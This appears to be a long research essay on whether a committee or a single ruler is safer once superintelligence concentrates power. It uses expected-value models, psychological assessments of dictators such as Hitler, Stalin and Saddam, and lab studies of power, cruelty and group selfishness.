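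If the worst rulers would cause a catastrophe, a committee is safer than a single ruler, as long as it dilutes extreme wishes. Suppose each person independently has a 90% chance of being decent, which scores 1, and a 10% chance of being a sadist, which scores −1. The outcome is worth the average score of those in power, unless that average is below zero, in which case the result is a permanent catastrophe worth −100. A single ruler then has an expected value of −9.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100). A committee of seven has an expected value of about 0.5, because its average is below zero only if at least four members are sadists. Sah makes a less extreme version of this argument, in which one bad dictator can damage a country so badly that it performs poorly for many periods afterwards, even if centralisation has other advantages.

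When a committee divides up resources, each member can use their share entirely as they like, which may be a serious problem on some moral views. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays, considers views that count good and bad things separately and put an upper limit on how much the good can add. On one natural version, devoting even one part in 10²² of all resources to bad ends would lose at least half of the value the future could have had. A sadist with a seventh of the resources would be far above that threshold. On such a view, the committee that divides everything has a 52% chance of disaster, compared with 10% for the single ruler.

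The answer changes again if only rare values lead to the best outcomes. Forethought calls this idea "no easy eutopia" and illustrates it with a future whose value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is only about 0.03, but one future in a thousand scores about 0.48 or more. If seven leaders each drew their own five factors and averaged them, the expected value would still be 0.03, but they would have almost no chance of reaching 0.48. Averaging makes both very bad and exceptionally good values less likely.

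Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the values that would lead to the best future. A single ruler chosen at random has those values 0.1% of the time. A committee of seven chosen the same way has a majority with those values about once in 29 billion times. If the members divide resources equally, at least one has the right values about 0.7% of the time, but that person controls only a seventh of the resources. If value is proportional to resources, the expected value is 0.1% of the best possible, the same as under one ruler. The committee does better only if a member with the right values can turn a seventh of the resources into more than a seventh of the possible value.

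Trade might make that possible. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a majority who want a pleasant, fairly conventional society and a minority who want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If a committee member with the right values could get half of the best possible future by trading, the expected value would be about 0.35%, more than three times the single ruler's. Forethought treats concentrated power as an obstacle to good futures partly because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. In this comparison, the dictator does worse because he has no one to trade with. He is less likely than a committee to bring the right values, but he would control everything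 if he had them, which offsets the lower chance.

People gain most from trade when they care about different things, such as when they want different places or are willing to wait for different lengths of time. Sometimes one use of resources satisfies two people at once. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, for example, they can create beings who have both. Trade does much less when everyone wants as many galaxies as possible for one very specific purpose. Forethought points out that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Party leaders who agree that a doctrine is important but disagree about what it requires might be in the same position.

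People with incompatible projects can still agree to contribute to something they all value a little. *The value of moral diversity* describes such agreements with a simple utility function, in which each person gets 1 from a unit spent on their own project and m from a unit that anyone spends on a shared moral good. A single ruler spends on the shared good only if m is greater than 1. If seven leaders each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gets 7m, so all seven benefit if m is greater than 1/7. If m is 0.3, for example, a single ruler would spend nothing on the shared good, while each of the seven leaders would give up 1 and get 2.1, a net gain of 1.1.

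All these deals need enforcement. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, no member can credibly promise not to expel another later. Forethought expects superintelligence to make binding contracts possible. That would solve the problem if no member could order the AI to break a contract.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a colleague who does care gives up some resources. A sadist would be unusually good at making threats, because everyone would believe he would carry them out. On views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, the harm from carrying out only a few such threats could outweigh all the gains from trade. A sole ruler has no colleague to threaten, which is an advantage of one-person rule.

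*The value of moral diversity* weighs trade and better reflection against conflict and estimates that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000 to a million, assuming they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. If one person in 1,000 has the right values, a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes some people who do, while a group of seven almost certainly includes none. By this standard, a dictatorship and a politburo both have far too few powerholders, and the difference between them is minor.

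### Party leaders are not independent draws

Most of the committee's advantages so far depend on treating its members as separate draws from the population. But the leaders of a ruling party have usually spent decades in the same organisation, and often owe their positions to the same person.

Sah and Stiglitz's model of managers shows how much it can matter that one person appoints a whole committee. Suppose a good boss chooses good people 80% of the time and a bad boss does so 20% of the time. In the long run, half of all appointees are good, whether one boss chooses them all or several bosses choose separately. But if one boss chooses all seven members of a committee, the correlation between any two is 0.36, the square of the difference between 80% and 20%. The variance of their average is then 0.45s², where s² is the variance for one member, compared with 0.14s² if the members are independent.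 The chance that all seven are bad rises from 0.8% to about 10%.

We can add correlation to the example of the sadists in a simple way. With probability r, all seven members are of the same type, based on a single draw. Otherwise, each is a separate draw:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler is a sadist | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least four of seven are sadists | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |
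| At least one of seven is a sadist | 52% | 31% | 14% |

As r rises, both committee figures move toward 10%. Majority rule protects less when members are similar, but a similar group is also less likely to include a sadist who could take over alone. At r = 1, the committee is effectively one person, so the decision rule no longer matters.

A party's promotion system can also change how common a trait is among its leaders. If the system rewards cruelty and 30% of candidates for the top are sadists, a committee whose members are drawn independently has a sadistic majority 13% of the time. If 60% are sadists, the chance rises to 71%, compared with 60% for a single ruler. Majority rule favours whichever type is more common, so it protects people from bad leaders only if most of the leaders are better.

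Enforced doctrine is harder to interpret, because officials who would lose their jobs for dissenting will vote alike whatever they believe. Such pressure can also eventually change beliefs. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most of its members now disapprove of polygamy. But a party can enforce agreement only on questions it has thought about. A communist party has a position on private ownership of land, but probably not on what to do with other galaxies or whether digital minds have rights.

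On such questions, the members' values could be much less correlated than their voting record suggests. Forethought compares moral reflection to people walking from a shared starting point in slightly different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they are far apart. If anyone with superintelligent advice would arrive at the same correct moral view, as some people expect, even a global dictator might do well, and the number of rulers would hardly matter. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because people may not want to act on what such reflection would tell them. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their worldview, and a dictator could easily do the same with AI.

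## Personality assessments of twentieth-century dictators

Whether a committee is safer than a single ruler depends partly on how common cruelty is among people who reach the top. The committee calculation used an assumed rate of one sadist in ten people, but nobody has measured the rate among dictators. Researchers have assessed dictators at a distance, using biographies, questionnaires filled in by historians or exiles, and surveys of experts. These assessments fairly consistently describe many dictators as vain and ruthless, but it is much less clear whether many of them enjoyed other people's suffering.

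### What the biographies report

Althaus and Baumann build their case mainly on Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Each was responsible for millions of deaths, which proves that he was willing to kill but not that he enjoyed it. The evidence for sadism comes from smaller details, some better sourced than others.

The main evidence of Hitler's sadism is the execution of the men who tried to kill him in July 1944. On his instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire while a camera filmed their deaths. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann take the remark from a 1976 biography by John Toland. Speer knew Hitler well, but he spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler, and a story about Hitler's private sadism suited that purpose.

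Stalin turned on one old comrade after another. He also gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered that their loved ones watch, according to work by the political scientist Betty Glad that Althaus and Baumann cite. His signature on hundreds of execution lists puts his ruthlessness beyond doubt. The torture orders are weaker evidence of what he felt, since a ruler might torture people to extract confessions or frighten others.

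The most direct evidence that Mao was a sadist comes from *Mao: The Unknown Story*, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which claims that he took pleasure in watching torture. Many specialists distrust this book. Andrew Nathan, who studies Chinese politics, complained in a 2005 review that many of its discoveries came from sources nobody could check, and a later collection of critical reviews was titled *Was Mao Really a Monster?* The critics don't deny that millions died under Mao.

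Althaus and Baumann also name Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier of Haiti, Ceaușescu of Romania and Pol Pot as dictators who clearly had elevated dark traits. Pol Pot's regime killed well over a million Cambodians, yet his biographer David Chandler found that people who had met him often remembered a gentle, smiling man. Either he hid his cruelty very well or a ruler can cause deaths on that scale without being personally sadistic.

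As evidence of narcissism, Althaus and Baumann point to the enormous resources that most dictators put into personality cults. This is reasonable evidence, though a cult also has practical uses. If everyone has to praise the leader in public, his opponents can't easily find one another.

### Historians and exiles fill in a questionnaire

The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal tried to make such judgements more systematic. They used the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, a set of 225 statements that a rater marks on a four-point scale from strongly false to strongly true. An informant can complete one version on someone else's behalf. The inventory scores 14 personality disorders, mostly as the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines them. The average score is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. The inventory has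 scales for narcissism and sadism but none for Machiavellianism, and its antisocial scale is the closest it has to a measure of psychopathy.

Coolidge, Davis and Segal (*Understanding Madmen*, 2007) asked 19 academics who had studied Hitler for at least ten years to complete a personality inventory about him. Eight replied and five completed it. One who declined felt he was guessing too much for his answers to be worth anything.

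Coolidge and colleagues asked the raters to describe Hitler from the age of 18 until he became chancellor at 43, so that the scores would reflect his personality before he had power. They concede that this was probably impossible. Someone who has studied Nazi Germany for a decade can hardly set aside the Holocaust when judging whether the young Hitler was callous.

For Saddam Hussein, the raters were 11 Iraqis who had known him for a median of 24 years. For Kim Jong-il there was only one, a South Korean psychiatrist who had published on the political psychology of the two Koreas. Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, compared the results:

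| | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 academics | 11 acquaintances | 1 psychiatrist |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Psychotic thinking | 73.0 | 89.9 | 78.3 |

If scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 200 would score 76 or higher, and about one in 1,000 would score 81 or higher. Taken literally, the scores would mean that all three men were extraordinarily disturbed.

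The scores for psychotic thinking are a good reason not to take the assessments literally. This scale covers hallucinations, delusions and extreme paranoia. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 30,000 would score as high as Saddam. Yet he remained president for 24 years in a country where rivals had overthrown several of his predecessors. It seems more likely that his raters, who had good reason to fear him, agreed with nearly every alarming statement about him.

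A high sadism score is good evidence that a dictator was cruel, but weaker evidence that he wanted suffering for its own sake, which is the sense of sadism that matters most here. Sadistic personality disorder comes from the 1987 edition of the diagnostic manual, which listed eight signs and required four for a diagnosis. Only one of the eight was taking pleasure in suffering. Others included using violence to establish dominance, getting one's way by frightening people, and disciplining subordinates unusually harshly. Almost any brutal dictator would meet four of the criteria, whether or not he enjoyed the suffering he caused.

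The raters agreed only moderately. The median correlation between Hitler's raters was 0.72 across all the inventory's scales but 0.55 across the 14 personality disorders, and one pair of raters had a correlation of only 0.11. Their sadism scores for him ranged from 68 to 83. Even close agreement wouldn't prove much, because the academics had presumably read many of the same books. Coolidge and colleagues suggest that Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers could have rated Hitler too. That would help, because pathology that even his admirers reported would be much harder to attribute to bias.

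A comparison group would have helped even more. All three dictators scored highest on the same six disorders, and the correlation between any two profiles was 0.76 or higher. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate a mild autocrat, or a widely hated official who had never hurt anybody, so we can't tell whether the shared profile is specific to dictators or whether raters would give it to anyone they detest.

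Some of the finer comparisons depend on tiny differences in scores. For the top six disorders alone, Coolidge and Segal reported that Kim resembled Saddam (a correlation of 0.67) far more than he resembled Hitler (0.20). Scoblete (2011) repeated these figures in *The Psychology of Dictatorship* just after Kim's death. The correlations come from ranking six scores, several of them nearly tied. If the psychiatrist's answers had given Kim one more point on the antisocial scale, his correlation with Hitler would have been 0.60.

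In 1993 the psychologist John Mayer proposed criteria for a "dangerous leader disorder". According to Coolidge and colleagues, he found that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of them than Churchill, Eisenhower and the first President Bush. But the criteria included murdering rivals, running a secret police and committing genocide. Because they identify leaders by the terrible things they have already done, they can't show that personality was the cause.

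### Assessments made before the outcome was known

Assessments written at the time are less affected by hindsight. In 1943, the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, received separate profiles of Hitler from Walter Langer and Henry Murray. Although they used similar sources, Langer thought Hitler was close to psychotic, while Murray placed his overall personality within the normal range, with heavy qualifications. Both correctly expected him to kill himself if Germany lost.

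A profile of Saddam was less successful. In March 2003, the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics (2003) described him as a malignant narcissist and saw an elevated risk that he would kill himself rather than surrender. American soldiers captured him alive that December. His capture doesn't refute the forecast, which was only of elevated risk. The two correct forecasts about Hitler are also too few to validate the method.

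Profiles may be more reliable for narrower purposes. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* credits CIA profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat with helping President Carter understand how each man negotiated. Analysts can study how a leader has negotiated in the past, but nobody can directly observe what he would do with unlimited power until he has it.

Early impressions of future dictators were often mild. Majalla's *Saddam Hussein* quotes a British government assessment from November 1969, ten years before he became president. It called him a "presentable young man" whom people had first regarded as a party extremist, and added that "responsibility may mellow him". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Saddam Hussein* (2007) recounts that he had by then taken part in a failed attempt to assassinate Iraq's military ruler, so the British had some evidence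 of what he was like.

Althaus and Baumann give examples of similar mistakes. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Politicians sometimes praise a foreign leader because they need his cooperation, so Chamberlain's and Truman's statements may not show what they privately believed. Still, if dark traits were as obvious as later raters make them seem, more people should have noticed them earlier.

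A ruling party that wanted to keep such people out would face the same difficulty. Much psychopathy research uses prisoners, and a standard checklist gives points for both impulsiveness and lack of guilt. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people lack guilt but have excellent self-control, so they are unlikely to end up in prison or a psychiatrist's office. The party's leaders would have to identify someone who had spent decades learning to impress them.

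People who have met a dictator may disagree about him. *Kim Jong-il* (2006) found no consensus about Kim's essential character in the public statements of people who had known or met him. Coolidge and Segal thought his title "Dear Father" bordered on the delusional. But such official praise was a family tradition in North Korea, and a ruler can approve a slogan without believing it. The journalist Howard French argued against seeing Kim as a madman.

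People can also use diagnosis to attack political opponents. After the First World War, many psychiatrists publicly declared the exiled Kaiser Wilhelm II mentally ill. None of them had examined him, and their motives varied with their politics. Saddam's raters and Kim's South Korean rater may have been fair, but they all had reasons to judge these leaders harshly.

### Comparing autocrats with other politicians

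*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) has a comparison group, which most of this research lacks. It covers 157 candidates in 81 elections around the world between June 2016 and July 2019. Fourteen of them had a reputation as autocrats and had won power or high office, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. After each election, scholars of that country's politics rated the candidates' personalities. More than 1,800 scholars took part, and an average of about six rated each candidate.

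On a scale from 0 to 4, the results for the dark triad were:

| | Autocrats | All other candidates | Right-wing candidates who were not autocrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Nai and Toros give effect sizes of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.51 standard deviations for the gaps between autocrats and all other candidates. These figures seem to come from a formula for groups of equal size, but the study compared 14 autocrats with 143 other candidates. With those group sizes, the same test results imply gaps of about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. On psychopathy, a randomly chosen autocrat would then outscore a randomly chosen other candidate about 80% of the time, compared with 68% using the published effect size.

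The raters' politics could explain part of the gap. On average they placed themselves slightly to the left, at 4.4 out of 10, and all 14 autocrats were on the right. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy shrank from 0.90 to 0.50 points. Left-leaning scholars may rate the right harshly in general, or right-wing candidates may actually be more psychopathic. In either case, some of the original gap was not due to autocracy.

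What remains may still partly reflect the autocrats' reputations. Nai and Toros chose them because observers often describe them as autocrats, and the raters would have known those descriptions. A scholar who has read about Duterte's support for extrajudicial killings will agree that he "tends to be callous or insensitive", one of the two statements used to measure psychopathy. That inference is sensible, but it means that the psychopathy score is partly a measure of his policies.

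The study covered only candidates in elections, so none of the 14 ruled a closed dictatorship at the time. The survey also did not measure sadism. The results support the view that politicians with autocratic tendencies are more narcissistic and ruthless than their rivals. But narcissism was high among politicians generally, and Emmanuel Macron also scored above 3.5.

In *King of the Mountain*, the psychiatry professor Arnold Ludwig (2002) covered far more rulers in less psychological detail. He gathered information on 1,941 twentieth-century rulers and studied 377 of them closely, mainly from biographies. He found that alcohol or drug addiction, paranoia and mood disorders were common among some types of ruler. None of these is part of the dark tetrad. He also concluded that the only attribute rulers as a whole shared was a fervent desire to rule.

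Ludwig sorted his rulers into six types: monarchs, tyrants, visionaries, authoritarians, transitional leaders and democrats. In an interview with C-SPAN (2002), he described tyrants as ruling mostly for power and perks, and gave Duvalier and Saddam as examples. He classed Mao and Stalin as visionaries, who wanted to remake society according to their own ideas. With an obedient superintelligence, a tyrant who wants luxury could soon have as much as he likes and might lose interest in oppressing anyone. A visionary would still want to remake people against their will, and would have much better tools for doing it.

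Ludwig also told C-SPAN that 74% of dictators had been involved in a war or civil rebellion while in office, compared with 37% of democratic leaders. He saw this as a point in democracy's favour. It may be, but dictators often stay in office longer and so have more time to get into a war. If every leader had a 10% chance of war each year, someone who ruled for ten years would have a 65% chance of at least one war, and someone who ruled for four years would have a 34% chance, even if their characters were identical.

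### How common the traits are

Narcissism and ruthlessness are well attested among notorious dictators, with evidence including signed orders, accounts from people who knew them, and decades of public behaviour. There is much less evidence that they took pleasure in suffering. For Hitler it depends on Speer's word, and for Mao on a disputed biography. The evidence about Stalin mostly concerns what he ordered, and the sadism scores for Saddam and Kim don't separate enjoyment from brutality.

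This evidence can't show how common sadism is among dictators. Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators with dark traits, while Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means after 1946 alone. Even if all ten were sadists, dividing ten by 316 to get about 3% wouldn't give a usable estimate, because nobody has assessed most of the others. A percentage would also need a cut-off for who counts as a sadist, and an article in The Psychologist warns against thinking of psychopaths as a distinct group of people.

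We also can't estimate the share of dictators who are sadists by looking only at the worst regimes. Suppose that 5% of dictators are sadists, that half of the sadists commit a mass atrocity, and that 10% of the other dictators do. Out of 1,000 dictators, 25 sadists and 95 others would then commit atrocities. Sadists would make up 21% of the dictators who committed atrocities, about four times their share of all dictators, but non-sadists would still have committed most of the atrocities.

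This uncertainty greatly affects the comparison between one ruler and seven. If 2% of potential leaders are sadists, a committee of seven independently drawn members has a 13% chance of including at least one sadist, who might take it over. If 30% are, the chance is 92%. We can't tell from the personality research which case is closer to the truth.

### Do cruel people rise, or does ruling make them cruel?

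If dictators are more ruthless than other people, the simplest explanation is that ruthless people are better at winning power. Althaus and Baumann argue that in an unstable state without the rule of law, anyone reluctant to commit murder or betray friends is at a serious disadvantage. Saddam fits this pattern, since he was a would-be assassin long before he became president.

Nai studied 122 candidates in 55 national elections and found that those whom experts rated higher in psychopathy tended to do better, as did those rated higher in conscientiousness and openness. Experts in this research programme rated candidates after the vote, so knowing who won may have led them to see ruthlessness in the winners.

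If competition for power selects ruthless people, rulers who inherit their position should have more ordinary personalities. Kim Jong-il succeeded his father, yet his sadism score was almost identical to Saddam's. This is very weak evidence against selection, because the score comes from a single rater and Kim's father had other sons to choose from. Finding out whether some ways of choosing a successor filter out cruel candidates would require studying the records of succession.

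Another possibility is that power changes people, and some laboratory evidence supports this too. Glad's *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) is the best-known account of how this might happen to a dictator. It concerns malignant narcissism, which combines grandiosity, paranoia, cruelty and a weak conscience, and has never been an official diagnosis. She argues that such a person's boldness, deceit and skill at intimidation help him to seize power. Once he has it, nobody dares to contradict him and he can act out fantasies that he used to keep in check. His cruelty then continues after it no longer serves any political purpose, his grasp of reality weakens and he takes on more than he can manage.

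Glad applied this account to Hitler, Stalin and Saddam. It fits Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait quite well, but it was designed to fit men like these, because her definition of a tyrant already includes extreme cruelty. In a review of research on narcissistic leaders, Rosenthal observed that writers often use a leader's grandiosity to explain both his rise and his downfall. Because grandiosity is used to explain both, it doesn't help much in predicting either.

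Hitler's decline also had other possible causes. Murray dated the decline to November 1942, when the war was turning against Germany, and two later researchers blamed amphetamines. Power, defeat and drugs all affected him at about the same time, so we can't separate their effects by studying him alone.

If Glad is right, choosing leaders carefully isn't enough, because a general secretary who behaved decently while colleagues could remove him might behave very differently once they couldn't. Her account is reassuring in that tyrants tend to ruin themselves through overreach. An aligned superintelligence would probably prevent that ruin, because it could warn its controller about a disastrous plan or find a way to make the plan succeed.

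The job itself may also require cruelty, in which case fairly ordinary people would do much the same in a dictator's place. Days after becoming president in 1979, Saddam had a party meeting filmed as guards led out dozens of supposed traitors, and he circulated the film. A sadist might have enjoyed this, but a frightened man with no taste for cruelty could have done the same to show Iraqi officials what would happen to them if they were disloyal.

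Against this, Althaus and Baumann point to autocrats who did far less harm, including Lee Kuan Yew, Atatürk, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev. These examples show that an autocrat need not behave like Stalin, but they are weaker evidence about personality, because people tend to see good character in rulers who achieved good results. Lee detained opponents without trial, and Atatürk's government killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in the late 1930s. Juan Carlos is an unusual autocrat because he is known mainly for helping to end the autocracy.

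The Soviet leaders make a closer comparison, because they shared an ideology and led the same party. Nikita Khrushchev helped to carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, yet after Stalin died he released huge numbers of prisoners and denounced the terror. His personality presumably hadn't changed much, but he no longer answered to Stalin, and his colleagues could remove him, as they eventually did. Khrushchev may well have been a kinder man than Stalin, but he never had Stalin's power, so we don't know what he would have done with it.

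If rulers are cruel because the job demands it, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow should have less need for cruelty. But Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, and the worst of the terror came in 1937 and 1938. He may still not have felt safe. All three dictators whom Coolidge and Segal compared had high paranoia scores, between 77.8 and 79.3, though paranoia isn't part of the dark tetrad. An aligned superintelligence could make such a ruler secure, but he might still be cruel if he didn't believe he was safe.

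## Experiments and surveys on power, cruelty and group decisions

Dictators are unlikely to take part in controlled experiments, but psychologists and economists have studied many thousands of ordinary people. Their results can help answer questions that the assessments of dictators left open, such as how common cruelty is and whether power makes people behave worse. The studies also cover how people behave when they decide as a group, which research on individual dictators can't.

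### How common dark traits are

The forum essay *What is malevolence?* collects estimates of how common psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder are in the general population. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults in Western countries, put the rate of psychopathy at 4.5%. Studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, which heavily weights criminal behaviour, found only 1.2%. Another meta-analysis estimated the rate of narcissistic personality disorder at 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. A survey of 43,093 Americans found that 6.2% had the disorder on one reading of the criteria and 1.0% on a much stricter one.

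The chance that a committee includes at least one person who meets the criteria for psychopathy depends heavily on which estimate of the rate is used. For seven people drawn at random, the chance is 8% if the rate is 1.2% and 28% if it is 4.5%. Among managers, executives and some other professionals, the rate was 12.9%, which would raise the chance to 62%. *What is malevolence?* also warns that an autocracy might select so strongly for dark traits that their frequency among ordinary people hardly matters.

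There is no comparable estimate for sadism. The closest is one item in a questionnaire that more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries completed. Almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Some were probably joking, and the statement fits revenge better than sadism, since anyone who would accept hell to see a person suffer probably has a particular enemy in mind. About 12% disagreed with the statement that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, which suggests callousness but not necessarily pleasure in hurting people.

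### Cruelty that people think is deserved

Sadists usually have to hide what they enjoy, but a party member can openly demand that traitors suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey about an extreme version of this wish. Researchers asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever. They focused on respondents who agreed and also said that the most evil people should feel unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, deserves this.

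The share of respondents who met all these conditions was 11–14% in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in China are not religious, so belief in an actual hell can't fully explain the result.

The percentages are not very reliable. They cover only the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, didn't report answering with complete honesty, or gave badly inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, just 13% of the sample remained. Even then, 51% of the remaining Pakistanis agreed with creating hell but only 10.5% met all the conditions. Someone who skims the questions to earn money quickly may agree only to express a dislike of evil people. The differences between countries are also hard to interpret, partly because the researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one company and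 the non-Western samples through another.

Very few people who give such answers would torture a prisoner themselves. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that a person with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to say what they want, which is not much harder than answering a survey.

Support for creating hell correlated at only 0.25 with sadism, so many supporters are probably not especially sadistic and may think they are being just. This matters because a committee mainly protects people from members whose wishes are unusual. Suppose 20% of potential leaders want eternal torment for their enemies. A single ruler would then want it 20% of the time, but a committee of seven independently drawn members would have a majority in favour only 3% of the time. If a party taught this as doctrine and promoted believers until 80% of candidates held it, the chance would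 be 80% for a single ruler and 97% for the committee. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that collective decisions would plausibly block the worst outcomes, but it assumes that fanatics remain a minority.

Members of a fanatical movement may also try to outdo one another in proving their loyalty, so a committee of them could adopt a harsher policy than most of them would have chosen alone.

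### Hurting people for no gain

Survey answers have no financial consequences, so economists have looked for cruelty in games played for money. In the joy-of-destruction game, two anonymous players can each destroy some of the other's money without gaining any themselves, and in many versions they have to pay to do it. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review these experiments and cite a meta-analysis in which people chose destruction about 30% of the time.

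Fear seems to explain much of this. In one experiment, where a player could pay to wipe out the other player's earnings and prevent retaliation, the destruction rate was 78% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. In a similar experiment, the rates were about 50% and 4%. But other studies in which only one player could do harm found rates of 11% and 15.5%, so fear doesn't explain all of it.

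A ruler whom nobody can threaten is like the player who can't be attacked, which is fairly encouraging. Committee members who could each turn the AI on the others are more like the players who fear a first strike, and they might behave much worse than their characters would suggest.

People are also more destructive when they can hide it. In the original version of the game, they destroyed money 8.5% of the time when the victim would know what they had done, and nearly 40% of the time when the victim might blame chance. Jeon and Mago also describe an experiment with over 400 Americans in which players destroyed more once they knew the other person's political party. Players did this to strangers for no gain, which makes it more believable that party leaders would do it to people they regard as enemies.

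### Whether power corrupts

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people power at random, so ruthless people were no more likely than others to get it.

In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders and decided how much money they and their followers would receive. The least powerful leaders had one follower and three options. They could leave the default payments alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Other leaders had three followers, a fourth option that gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180 in total, or both. The estimated chance that a leader would profit at the followers' expense was:

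| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Having more power also changed the payoffs of a selfish choice. With three followers, the loss of 60 points came to only 20 each, and the fourth option tripled the leader's gain. Leaders may therefore have been responding to larger rewards and less harm to each person, without their values changing. Power changes a dictator's options in much the same way, though. Bendahan and colleagues observe that a leader who steals from the treasury takes very little from each citizen.

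The second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Every leader started with one follower. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after another five they got the chance to take much more money.

Most leaders broke their own rule at least once. Of those who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% kept their word in the last ten rounds if their power stayed the same, compared with 19% if it grew. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 39% in the last. For the others, it stayed at about 14%.

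Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. This is discouraging for a party that hopes to avoid the problem by choosing an honest general secretary, although a study of 168 leaders could easily miss a modest protective effect. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but this result is less secure because it comes from the second experiment alone, whereas the main effect of power appeared in both. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, might link power to corruption in people with high testosterone.

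These leaders earned about $59 on average in the second experiment, and the worst they could do was reduce another student's payment. The results are good evidence that a little extra power can lead ordinary people to break rules they had just endorsed. They don't show how much further someone would go with a country at stake, or whether a politician who has held power for thirty years would still change. Followers couldn't remove any of the leaders, even the least powerful, so the experiments didn't test accountability, which is the main difference between a dictator and a general secretary whose colleagues can dismiss him.

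### Groups are often more selfish than individuals

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game* (Cason and Mui, 1997) compared individuals with teams of two. Individuals gave away 26.1% of their money and teams gave away 27.6%. The more generous member tended to dominate the team's decision.

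Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2007), in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, tried to replicate this result and found the opposite. They had 90 students each divide €5 alone, then in teams of three, then alone again. The students gave 19% alone, 11% in teams and 13% alone again. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the drop, because a control group who made all three decisions alone gave about the same amount each time.

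Luhan and colleagues also concluded that the most selfish member had the greatest influence, which would be worrying for a politburo, but their evidence is weak. About a third of the students gave nothing in the first round, so the most selfish members of many teams had probably made the same choice, which leaves few differences among them to compare. The statistical model also explained only 8% of the variation between teams.

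Cason and Mui's teams talked face to face, while the later teams typed anonymous messages, which may explain why the results differ. Politburo members know one another very well, so Cason and Mui's experiment is the better comparison in this respect. But its result is an exception, since teams have been more selfish and less trusting than individuals in most experiments across a range of games.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of how groups and individuals behave in situations such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each side can gain by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Groups facing groups were generally more competitive than individuals facing individuals. This finding is much more secure than either result from the dictator game because it rests on so many comparisons. It suggests that a ruling party could be more aggressive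 toward a rival state than a single ruler would be. But a dictator also acts on behalf of a state and talks to advisers, so he may behave more like a group than like a student playing alone.

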